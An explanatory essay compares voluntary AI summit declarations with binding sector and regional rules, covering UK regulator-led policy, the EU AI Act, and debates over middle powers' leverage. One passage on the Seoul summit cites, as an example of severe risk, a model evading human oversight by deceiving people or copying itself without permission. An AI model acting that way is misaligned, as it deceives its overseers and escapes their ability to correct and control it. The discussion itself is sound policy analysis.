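# Sector and regional rules for AI safety as an alternative to global summit agreements

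## Summits, sector rules and regional laws: what each one is

Governments have met at four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, and each time they issued a joint text on how to develop the technology safely and share its benefits. Meanwhile, legislatures and regulators have written narrower rules, or extended existing ones, to cover the AI in medical devices, cars and banks, or the AI that firms sell within one jurisdiction, such as the European Union (EU). Officials, researchers and companies disagree about which approach protects people better. Supporters of narrow rules point out that these are enforceable, while those who favour international agreement answer that some dangers from AI, such as help with building a biological weapon, cross borders and industries.

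### The terms

A *summit declaration* is a joint text that governments endorse at an international AI summit. The first was the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, and all have been voluntary.

*Binding law* consists of rules that courts or regulators can enforce against those they cover. A company that sells a medical device in the United States without the required clearance can face seizure of its inventory and a court injunction. *Soft law* means guidance, codes and principles that create no legal duty by themselves, though a regulator may still press firms to follow them. One example is the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for companies building advanced AI, which the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed in 2023. Summit declarations are also soft law, but their main parties are governments rather than companies.

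A *sector rule* governs one field of activity, including the AI used in it. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that looks for tumours in scans, using powers over medical devices that Congress gave it decades before such software existed. A *horizontal law* governs AI itself, whatever field it is used in. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known example. It is also a *regional rule*, which is a rule made by one jurisdiction, such as a US state, or by a group of neighbouring states, such as the EU.

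A *general-purpose model*, such as one of the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. The most capable of these at any given time are *frontier models*. A model's *developer* is the company that trains it, as OpenAI trains the GPT models. A *deployer* is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, such as a hospital that uses a note-taking assistant built on a GPT model. Regulators of a single field mostly deal with deployers and with the makers of finished products, but a frontier model's developer makes many of the decisions that shape its dangers.

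### The summit series

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) together with the EU, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The signatories worried mainly about frontier AI, which they saw as having the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or developers losing control of their models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, support an international research network, and write risk-based policies in their own countries. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration gave a date for the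 next meeting but set no deadlines for these commitments.

South Korea and the United Kingdom ran that meeting in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three texts, all published by the Australian Government in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration and an annex, setting out their ambition to link their publicly backed AI safety institutes and similar bodies in an international network. They also noted safety pledges that frontier developers made at the time of the summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed a longer statement. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, was not one of the 27.

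The ministers in Seoul came closer to a checkable promise than anyone at any other summit has. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their two examples were a model that might meaningfully help non-state groups make or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and one that might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit, in France.

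That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and its statement contains no thresholds. The organisers had widened the agenda to five topics, including the future of work, innovation and culture. The main results were a platform for "public interest AI", an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. The signatories praised the safety work of the two earlier summits, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Press counts vary a little, perhaps because some versions of the list, such as the one in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), also include international organisations, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face.

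China and India signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined, for reasons that seem to have been nearly opposite. The British minister Twycross (2025) wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little in it on the harder questions of national security and too little "practical clarity on global governance". The American government gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays reports that American officials objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Vice President JD Vance had told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

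Both countries were back on the list a year later, when India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed its declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 within three days, the news agency IANS (2026) reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now publishes with the official text has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include China, Russia, Iran and the United States.

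The New Delhi signatories mainly wanted to spread AI's benefits. They took note of a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of use cases for countries to copy, a shared library of safety tools and benchmarks, and a network of scientific institutions, all of which they described as voluntary. On safety, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of suitable policy frameworks. The declaration does not contain the words "frontier" or "risk", and there was little in it for an American administration wary of regulation to reject. The British signature is harder to reconcile with the United Kingdom's objection in Paris, since the New Delhi text is no more specific about global governance or national security than the Paris text it had rejected.

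None of these texts is binding. The clearest evidence is that the EU handled them under its separate procedure for endorsing documents without legal force. Papers from the Council of the European Union show that the EU used this procedure for Bletchley (*End of written procedure*, 2023), all three Seoul texts (*Information to the Council and request for endorsement*, 2024) and Paris (*Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). A paper filed on the Austrian Parliament's website as *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) shows the same for New Delhi.

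The Seoul file also gives an idea of how quickly governments can agree such a text. National delegates met on 8 May 2024 to discuss the drafts, and ministers were due to approve the final versions on 21 May, the day the summit opened. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption. A declaration is quicker partly because nobody has to work out who will inspect what, or what happens to a firm that refuses.

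Over the four summits, the number of endorsers roughly tripled, while the commitments on severe risks became more specific in Seoul and then almost disappeared. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment the London think tank published during the New Delhi meeting, attributes this loss to overcrowding, because safety once defined the agenda and now competes with many other aims. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* points instead to the hosts, each of which shaped a summit around its own concerns. Four meetings are too few to tell which explanation is right. Seoul only partly fits the first, since its ministers agreed the most specific text of the series with almost as many countries as at Bletchley, although without China.

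Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the United Arab Emirates is due to host the next in 2028. There is no Geneva text to sign yet. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the aim as "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the event, which could mean either another declaration or something firmer. The *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), based on a consultation by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, found clear frustration with summits that produce principles but no implementation.

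### Coverage and reach

Critics of the summits often call for something "smaller" or "more concrete", but "smaller" can mean two different things. A rule can cover the AI in one field rather than all AI, or it can apply in one jurisdiction rather than many countries. Chatham House, for example, expects solutions to come from "smaller expert or regional gatherings". A regional gathering is limited to one part of the world but may still deal with every use of AI, while an expert gathering may limit the subject and include people from anywhere. Chatham House's own example of expert work is a scientific report on AI safety by researchers from many countries.

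The two choices give four combinations, and each of them already exists.

| | AI in every field | AI in one field |
|---|---|---|
| **Many countries** | Bletchley Declaration (voluntary) | UN vehicle regulations (binding in countries that apply them) |
| **One jurisdiction** | EU AI Act (binding) | US medical device rules (binding) |

The labels are approximate. "Many countries" does not mean all of them. Bletchley began with 28 countries and the EU, and the United States does not apply the UN vehicle regulations, which let a car approved in one participating country be sold in another. "Every field" excludes military AI, since a note attached to the Paris statement limits it to civil uses, in line with the earlier summits. The EU's AI Act also exempts military systems. It places many of its heaviest duties on uses in particular areas, such as hiring and credit, which makes it closer to a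 bundle of sector rules than the word "horizontal" suggests.

Only one of the four examples is voluntary, and it is also the broadest, but a text's legal force is separate from its breadth. States can accept binding obligations that apply across borders and fields. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has drawn up a treaty on AI, and the Council of the European Union's *Declarations of the European Union* (2025) sets out how the EU would apply the treaty to private companies. Narrow rules can also be non-binding. Alongside the device law that it enforces, the FDA issues guidance on AI that companies are free to ignore if they can meet the law's requirements another way. A binding sector rule and a voluntary declaration therefore differ in both scope and legal force, and some of the sector rule's advantage may come from enforcement rather than its narrow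 scope.

Declarations and narrower rules can work together. At Bletchley the signatories expected each country to write its own policies and accepted that these would differ. In Seoul the ministers recognised that managing the risks of frontier models was a task for governments "in our respective jurisdictions". In the letter explaining why the United Kingdom had stayed out of the Paris statement, Twycross also wrote that the government wanted AI legislation at home and that this must fit within a broader global approach. On this view, a declaration is a first step and should be judged by whether rules follow. The case for treating the two as alternatives is that ministers, regulators and technical experts have limited time, and months spent on a summit text leave less time to write rules that an inspector could apply.

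How much that matters depends on where the harm occurs. If a hospital's scan-reading software misses tumours, the people harmed are mostly that hospital's patients, and a medical regulator in the same country can order the maker to fix or withdraw the product. If a developer releases a frontier model with weak safeguards, someone on another continent may use it to attack a power grid, and the regulator there has no authority over the developer. The second case is *spillover*, harm to people outside the jurisdiction or field where the decision was made. A narrow rule has a clear advantage in the first case but leaves a gap in the second, which a voluntary declaration does not fill merely by having more signatures. Most real risks lie somewhere between these cases, so we need to ask, for each risk, whether a rule that covers fewer kinds of AI, a smaller territory or both would prevent more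 harm than a broad declaration.

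## The case for rules made sector by sector

The idea that governments should regulate uses of AI one field at a time is older than the summits. In 2016, a panel of 17 experts wrote a report for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) on how AI might change a North American city by 2030. They concluded that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided". *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, later quoted that line with approval.

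The panel argued that nobody had a clear definition of AI and that its risks differ greatly from one field to another. A driverless car may injure a pedestrian, while a program that scores loan applicants may treat one racial group worse than another, and a single rule is unlikely to prevent both. The panel wanted each industry to have its own rules for the software it used, and governments to hire people who could check that software. It also expected AI to advance gradually, and was writing when most systems did only one job.

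### The United Kingdom's regulator-led approach

Seven years later the United Kingdom made a similar idea national policy. The government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Each regulator would decide what the principles meant for the firms it oversaw. The paper proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. The principles were soft law, but the equality, product safety and financial laws that these regulators enforce remained binding.

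Ministers expected to add a legal duty for regulators to show "due regard" to the principles, but they have not done so. In June 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords was still asking for the principles to be put into statute (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government did issue guidance to regulators in February 2024, according to the law firm Ashurst's *United Kingdom*. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, lists £10 million for regulators' AI skills, a central team to keep a register of AI risks, and a pilot advice service that several regulators run together.

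UK governments have gone further in accepting the need for binding AI rules than in making them. In 2024 the Conservative government accepted that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable general-purpose systems (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). Labour then won an election on a promise of binding regulation for the few companies that build them. By September 2026 the government had not announced an AI bill, although a spokesperson conceded that the existing framework might not always be enough (Business Quarter, 2026, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

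Within weeks, however, ministers had proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill. It would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If Parliament passes the clause, the government will have a power over AI companies that applies whatever sector their products are used in, a step deliberately avoided in the white paper.

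### The argument in four premises

The case for sector rules runs as follows.

1. The harm an AI system can do depends mainly on what people use it for.
2. The regulators of a field already know its harms, and many of them have licences to withdraw, inspectors to send and records of past incidents.
3. They can use these powers on AI without waiting for a new statute.
4. A narrow question, such as how many tumours a scan-reading program may miss, is easier to settle than "AI safety" as a whole.

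Supporters conclude that governments, which have limited time and staff, will prevent more harm by writing and enforcing rules for particular fields than by negotiating general ones.

To show that risk depends on use, the UK government gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, goes further and assigns different goals to different kinds of task. For instance, a system that acts on its own should above all be safe, while one that allocates benefits or opportunities should be fair and explainable.

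According to Park, the European Commission identified five characteristics that AI systems share and that cause problems, including opacity and dependence on data, and used them to justify one set of duties for all high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. Many AI systems are opaque, but the same problem may need different remedies in different sectors. A rejected borrower needs to know the reason for the decision to contest it, whereas a driver can safely follow a satnav without knowing why it chose a particular road. This argument for sector rules is weakest for general-purpose models, because their developers make important safety decisions before anyone has chosen a use.

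Existing regulators have an advantage partly because of their experience. A financial supervisor who has dealt with complaints about unfair lending for years has some idea of how often lenders acted unfairly before they used AI, and can see whether a new scoring program makes things worse. A new AI agency would have to collect that history or get it from existing regulators. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness discussing lawyers said that rules for one profession can draw on that profession's expertise, but warned that this could fragment the law across sectors.

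Laws that Parliament did not write specifically for AI can also apply to it. The white paper gives the example of a fictional insurer that wants to use an algorithm to set its premiums. Data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law could all apply to the company. The UK government used the example to show how hard it is for a firm to work out which rules it must follow. But the example also supports the case for sector rules, because a regulator could act against this insurer today, without waiting years for a new law.

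Regulators can only use the powers they have, though. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of British MPs and peers, found in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Existing law mostly applies once a system is in use. Regulators that want to act earlier will often need a new statute, and waiting for one removes much of the sector route's advantage in speed.

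A narrow question, such as how many tumours an AI system may miss, is easier to settle than the thresholds for severe risk that ministers planned in Seoul and left out in Paris. Missed tumours can be counted and compared with the number human radiologists miss, and a regulator has the job of setting the limit. General rules for powerful models are harder to draft, since a threshold based on today's leading systems soon goes out of date and a broad definition covers businesses with very different risks, as Business Quarter points out.

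Narrow questions are not necessarily the most important ones. A government that set its priorities by how quickly officials could agree might deal promptly with AI tools that read scans and leave biological weapons until last. Countries can also negotiate about a single danger, so a narrow focus is not unique to sector regulators.

### Instead of general rules, or before them?

Supporters of sector rules make a strong claim, that these rules should replace cross-sector laws and global agreements, and a weaker one, that sector rules should come first, with general rules added where they prove necessary.

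Park comes close to the strong claim. Park opposes both a single law for all AI and a central UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would rely on rules for particular uses. But Park's approach would still require a good deal of cooperation between governments, because it calls for common international standards for measuring risk and for national AI safety institutes to recognise each other's test results.

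Current British policy is a version of the weak claim. Ministers have kept existing regulators in charge while leaving room for further rules, and they have not given up on international texts. Breese reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a new global code. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reports that the House of Commons science committee similarly called the sectoral approach right in 2024, but urged the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved inadequate.

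Others want to keep sector rules and add to them now. Ritchie and colleagues propose a regulator for frontier developers alongside the rules on how AI is used. Business Quarter reports that OpenAI has backed binding British requirements for the few organisations that build the most capable models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights goes further and calls for an AI bill that covers the whole supply chain and for a single oversight body. It also wants the United Kingdom to keep a leading role in AI summits and to seek to join international declarations on AI safety.

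The weak claim, that sector rules should come first, is much easier to defend than the strong claim, that they are enough. Supporters of the strong claim must show that no serious danger falls outside every regulated field, and one important gap is enough to refute them. The weak claim requires them to show only that sector rules are the best use of the next year or two. However, governments that start with sector rules may never add anything else. British regulators were supposed to receive a duty of due regard after an initial trial period, and after more than three years they still do not have it.

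### Uses that no regulator covers

AI products do not always fit the boundaries between regulators, which governments drew for other purposes. The UK government admitted in 2023 that some risks arise across regulators' remits or in the gaps between them. That year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, found in *Regulating AI in the UK* that large parts of the economy had no regulator or only partial oversight. Its examples included recruitment, retail, policing, and government departments that use AI to administer benefits. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired a Lords committee on AI, expected the government's policy to produce "toothless exhortation" from regulators and nothing where no regulator existed.

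Supporters reply that some laws already apply across sectors. The Equality Act covers shops as well as banks, for example, so a use of AI that has no dedicated regulator may still be covered by law. They also argue that a government can extend a regulator's remit when it finds a gap. The United Kingdom did this for online harms, giving new powers to the communications regulator Ofcom after planning to create a separate body.

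The second reply works well when people can identify the field that lacks supervision. If nobody supervises hiring software, Parliament can assign someone to do it. The reply works less well when a product passes through several hands. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), members objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot the danger. For example, a hospital regulator can penalise a hospital, but the hospital may be unable to change the model it uses.

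British coverage has improved less since 2023 than one might expect from the new guidance and advice service. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body co-ordinates them. People harmed by a system that several regulators could investigate are the most exposed, because each regulator can reasonably think the case belongs to another. A co-ordinator with the power to assign cases would solve much of this without a law covering AI in every sector, but creating the co-ordinator would probably take legislation.

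### Regulators without AI staff or money

A regulator may have the right powers and still be unable to tell whether a company's test results mean anything. The Stanford panel worried in 2016 that officials without technical training might block a useful product, or take a company's word and approve a dangerous one. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Alan Turing Institute found in 2022 that British regulators lacked AI expertise and resources, and a year later ministers conceded that some regulators had limited capacity.

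Ministers then provided £10 million, a small sum that would come to less than £800,000 each if split evenly among 13 regulators. In February 2026 Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality regulator, told the human rights committee that resources were the biggest obstacle, Computer Weekly reports. Officials from Ofcom and the data protection regulator joined her in warning that a disconnected approach risked falling behind the technology. The government's own admission in 2023 supports the regulators, although they have an interest in asking for larger budgets.

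Defenders of the sector approach can answer that a shortage of experts is a problem for every kind of AI rule. A central AI regulator would recruit from the same small group of people, and would also have to learn about medicine, banking and road safety. This is a fair reply, but a shared technical team that advises all the regulators would probably use scarce specialists better than 13 separate teams. The United Kingdom already has much of what it needs for one. Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, began with £100 million, ten times the fund for regulators' skills. The regulators can enforce the law but struggle to test AI systems, so a right to call on the institute's staff would help them. However, the institute has no statutory powers and relies on developers to co-operate, and they might be less willing to do so if its staff also helped regulators.

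### When "sector-based" means deregulation

Some people who call for "proportionate" rules on "uses rather than technology" want strong regulators in each field, while others mainly want fewer rules. The two groups disagree about what a regulator should do when preventing harm would slow a product down or make it more expensive.

AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, written by a Stanford panel, warned against regulation that stifles innovation but also endorsed tough transparency requirements and "meaningful enforcement". It drew on Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's study of privacy regulation in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, where rules were strict and detailed, companies tended to treat privacy as a matter of avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, looser goals backed by disclosure and real enforcement led more companies to hire privacy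 professionals and take responsibility themselves. A privacy study of five countries cannot prove much about AI, and the countries differ in many ways besides their privacy rules. The panel's preferred model still regulated companies, with fewer detailed instructions and plenty of enforcement.

*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023) found that Britain's sector-led approach could produce rules well suited to each context, but warned that the central government's growing emphasis on innovation threatened to undermine it. Later events gave that worry some support. According to Ritchie and colleagues, in January 2025 ministers replaced the head of the competition regulator, whose plans to promote growth they considered too weak. An analysis from the law firm Pinsent Masons includes a warning that regulators who put rights ahead of innovation could be overridden under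 the government's AI action plan. Witnesses to the human rights inquiry called the whole approach "deregulatory", according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*.

Microsoft and Meta were more favourable. Meta's representative told the same inquiry that the British strategy was in some respects "a global model", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Both companies also praised other parts of the British approach. Large developers may value clear and sensible rules, so their approval does not show that a policy is weak. Budgets and enforcement records are better evidence of its strength. The case for sector rules depends on regulators using their powers. A government that discourages them from doing so gives up the main advantage of sector rules over a voluntary declaration, even if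 it leaves every regulator in place.

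## The case for regional and national rules

Supporters of regional and national rules base their case on enforcement. A state gives a sector regulator its powers, and the state's courts enforce the regulator's decisions, whereas summits have no courts. For these supporters, whether a government can enforce a rule matters more than whether the rule covers one field or all of AI.

### What one jurisdiction can do alone

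Only a jurisdiction can fine a company or keep its product off the market. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). The office can enforce the rules on new models from 2026 and on older ones from 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Endorsing the New Delhi declaration gave governments no comparable powers.

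A legislature can also act without the consent of rivals. The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul never appeared in a summit declaration, but South Korea has since put a threshold for very large models into its own law, without needing China or the United States to agree.

People in different places also want protection from different things. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists four kinds of risk (Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*): environmental damage, such as electronic waste and the strain data centres put on water supplies; faults in AI systems, such as bias; structural harms, such as unemployment; and threats to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. The EU instead ranks uses of AI by how much harm they could do. Negotiators could fit both schemes into a global text only by leaving open which risks come first.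 This argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because even governments that disagree on most other issues want to keep them away from terrorists.

Finally, different laws can serve as trials. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer may argue that the model is an exception. South Korea set its threshold for extra duties at 10²⁶, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity criterion. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore face extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. After a few years, officials elsewhere could check whether the EU had caught dangerous models that South Korea missed or had mostly created paperwork.

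Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) similarly argues that other countries can learn from the code, which helps developers comply with the EU's rules, even though many countries are moving away from strict regulation. Business Times' *AI Rules Are Being Written Now* recommends that African governments study a wider range of regulatory approaches, including China's rules for particular applications and Singapore's practice of revising its guidance.

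Governments learn little from trying different laws unless somebody records the results. Schwab and colleagues found that most jurisdictions with incident-reporting duties leave unclear what firms must report or by when. Trying different laws also suits harms that are frequent and limited, since governments should not wait for a mass poisoning to learn which law is better. And the laws must lead to different products. If a developer sells the same model with the same safeguards in Paris and Seoul, governments can learn little about either law by comparing the two. Yet many supporters of the EU's Act hope developers will keep their products the same across markets.

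### Setting conditions of entry to a large market

These supporters want large markets to bind foreign developers. Most leading developers of general-purpose models are outside the EU, but they want European customers. Encompass' *Why does the GPAI Code of Practice matter to Europe* argues that the EU can use its early start and large consumer base to spread its approach to those companies. A developer that refuses to comply loses the European market, while one that complies may find it cheaper to sell its safer model everywhere than to maintain a second version. This spread of EU rules abroad is called the *Brussels effect*, and it would also benefit people in countries with no AI law.

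The argument depends on whether a developer can comply in one market at a time. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this between two other researchers, Christoph and Iradukunda. Christoph points out that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), made firms rebuild the systems that stored and processed their data, and it was then not worth running a second, weaker system alongside, whereas an AI company can keep the same trained model and give European customers fuller documents than others. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would be expensive.

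Both can be right about different duties. A developer may share a risk report only within Europe, but a safeguard trained into a model is present wherever that model is used. The market-entry argument is therefore strongest for rules that require changes to the model, which developers also have the most reason to resist.

### Leicht's case against steering from outside

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that AI safety campaigners in "middle powers" should work on how AI affects their own countries. Middle powers are countries with no frontier developer but enough economic or institutional weight to matter beyond their borders. Leicht thinks campaigners there are failing to steer AI development in the United States and China and should stop trying.

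He first claims that outside pressure does not work. He thinks the safety chapter of the EU's code is effective on paper, but doubts that the EU would enforce a requirement that became burdensome, because the developer could ask the US government to step in. He suspects that the transparency duties add little to SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. He thinks a campaign for "red lines" at the United Nations is even less likely to succeed, because the UN has no real power over an issue when a major state objects.

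Leicht thinks such laws used to work better because mid-level officials could settle the technical provisions before leaders at home or abroad took much notice. Companies then built their compliance systems around the law, which made it hard to remove when opposition arrived. He sees the GDPR as perhaps the main success of this approach. Each later law meets opposition sooner, before firms have adapted to it. Heads of government now pay attention to AI, and the US government watches closely who regulates American technology companies. European governments have to fear retaliation, and Leicht does not expect a Democratic president to welcome their rules either.

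He also argues that the effort does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and campaigners who announced that they wanted to constrain the United States from outside have made treaties harder to reach. Campaigners also lose influence at home when they ask ministers to use scarce leverage to benefit the whole world. Money, skilled staff and credibility are limited, so every campaign to regulate foreign developers leaves less for other work.

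Leicht would rather spend these resources on defences against misuse, since criminals may target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare. He also wants middle powers to secure an economic stake in AI. The US government could tax American AI companies and help workers who lose their jobs, but other governments may be able to do little as the income leaves their countries. His third aim is to prevent the uneven spread of AI from setting off conflicts between states.

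The following month, on the way to the New Delhi summit, Leicht wrote in *What AI Summits Are For* that the summits would not produce international governance, but that governments could still use them to share information, negotiate deals and repair their national strategies. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Ball write that the contest middle powers can win is adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

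Supporters of market-entry rules could answer that the EU only decides what firms may sell in Europe and does not regulate foreign development. Leicht accepts this as a legal principle but thinks it makes no practical difference. If a developer must change how it builds models to stay in a market it needs, the entry rule regulates development.

This leaves the EU choosing between duties that developers can easily meet, which will probably survive American pressure but may not make models safer, and duties that require developers to change their models, which invite that pressure. I would not dismiss the easier duties, though.

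A developer that has to report a serious incident to Brussels loses little by complying, and officials may learn of a danger they would otherwise have missed. California could pass SB 53, also a regional rule, because several frontier developers have their headquarters there. Leicht's argument applies to governments without such a developer, but it gives California a reason to legislate.

### Whether middle powers have leverage

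Leicht's advice would require more change from campaigners than from governments. Schwab and colleagues conclude that middle powers have "already made the pivot", because most of their rules apply to those who buy, deploy or distribute AI. They also identify gaps that each country could close alone. For example, many governments have set up institutes that evaluate AI models, but outside the EU these institutes cannot act on what they find. A legislature could give them that power without a treaty.

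Governments could also influence developers through purchasing. If several sizeable economies demanded the same safety evidence from every supplier, developers would have a reason to produce it wherever they are based. This might avoid some of the opposition Leicht expects, since declining to buy a product does not ban its sale.

Others think middle powers have much more leverage. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge points to the AI supply chain, where a country's bargaining power can far exceed its diplomatic influence. For instance, chipmakers depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the Netherlands could help cut a country off from advanced chips. The research group Forethought lists other sources of leverage, including data centres, diplomatic and military support, and a credible threat to side with China. It proposes using this leverage mainly to secure access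 to frontier models, but suggests that middle powers could also press the United States and China to slow reckless development.

The most ambitious plan, which Leicht singles out for criticism, comes from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement that takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would jointly escalate to sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation. Each new member would make it harder to stay out, until even the superpowers joined.

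The population threshold is hard to meet because a fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, roughly twice the combined population of the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. The coalition would need India or several other populous countries, many of which have had little part in writing AI rules so far. Leicht objects that any member could gain a great deal by defecting. Under the plan, members would act in unison and share the cost of retaliation, but a government could still do better by accepting a private offer from Washington.

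*Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has tested empirically how far middle powers can use their hold on the supply chain, but a recent episode showed their dependence on American AI models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Leicht wrote in *The Moonshot* that American officials had not seriously considered the effect on allies. A country that might suddenly lose access to such models will hesitate before threatening to shut a developer out.

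Leicht has since taken more seriously the possibility that allied democracies might have to build a frontier model themselves, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. He still prefers to bargain, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours he suggested that a country could offer to host about a gigawatt of data centres, built within one or two years, in return for the same commercial models that American customers get.

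Leicht and his critics therefore agree that some middle powers have something to trade, but disagree about what they should ask for. A government that offers a developer a data centre could request guaranteed access, advance notice of dangerous capabilities, or both. Leicht's case against demands that would slow a developer down is strong, but his case against requests for information is weaker. He also doesn't rule out middle powers influencing development later, if they first become stronger.

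Anthonio Oladimeji rejects the choice between national interest and global safety. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Leicht's essay, Oladimeji argues that a Nigerian official who understands the risks of misuse can both protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international talks. The argument works well for training and expertise, which a country can use for both purposes, but less well for bargaining power, which a government may be able to use only once.

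### Who writes the rules

Global agreements are a problem for many countries because other governments write them. Okolo and Raji give the example of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which five Latin American states helped to negotiate but no "Global Majority" country had signed by July 2025. They use that term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. Schwab and colleagues add that African states had no part in the negotiations, and that Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only after the text was open for signature.

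Okolo and Raji argue that countries need a role in drafting agreements, and that inviting them to sign a finished text is not enough. They see national and regional strategies as a promising alternative. Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed the Santiago Declaration in 2023, which stresses human rights and indigenous heritage. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide in 2024 that matches the amount of human oversight to the level of risk and gives organisations templates for assessing that risk. A summit in Rwanda in April 2025 led to the Africa Declaration on AI, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed.

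These texts reflect regional priorities better than those from the Bletchley and Paris summits did, but they are not binding either. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's strategy as non-binding guidance that could serve as a basis for a binding regional instrument. So far, these governments have gained more say over the wording but no courts or fines to enforce it.

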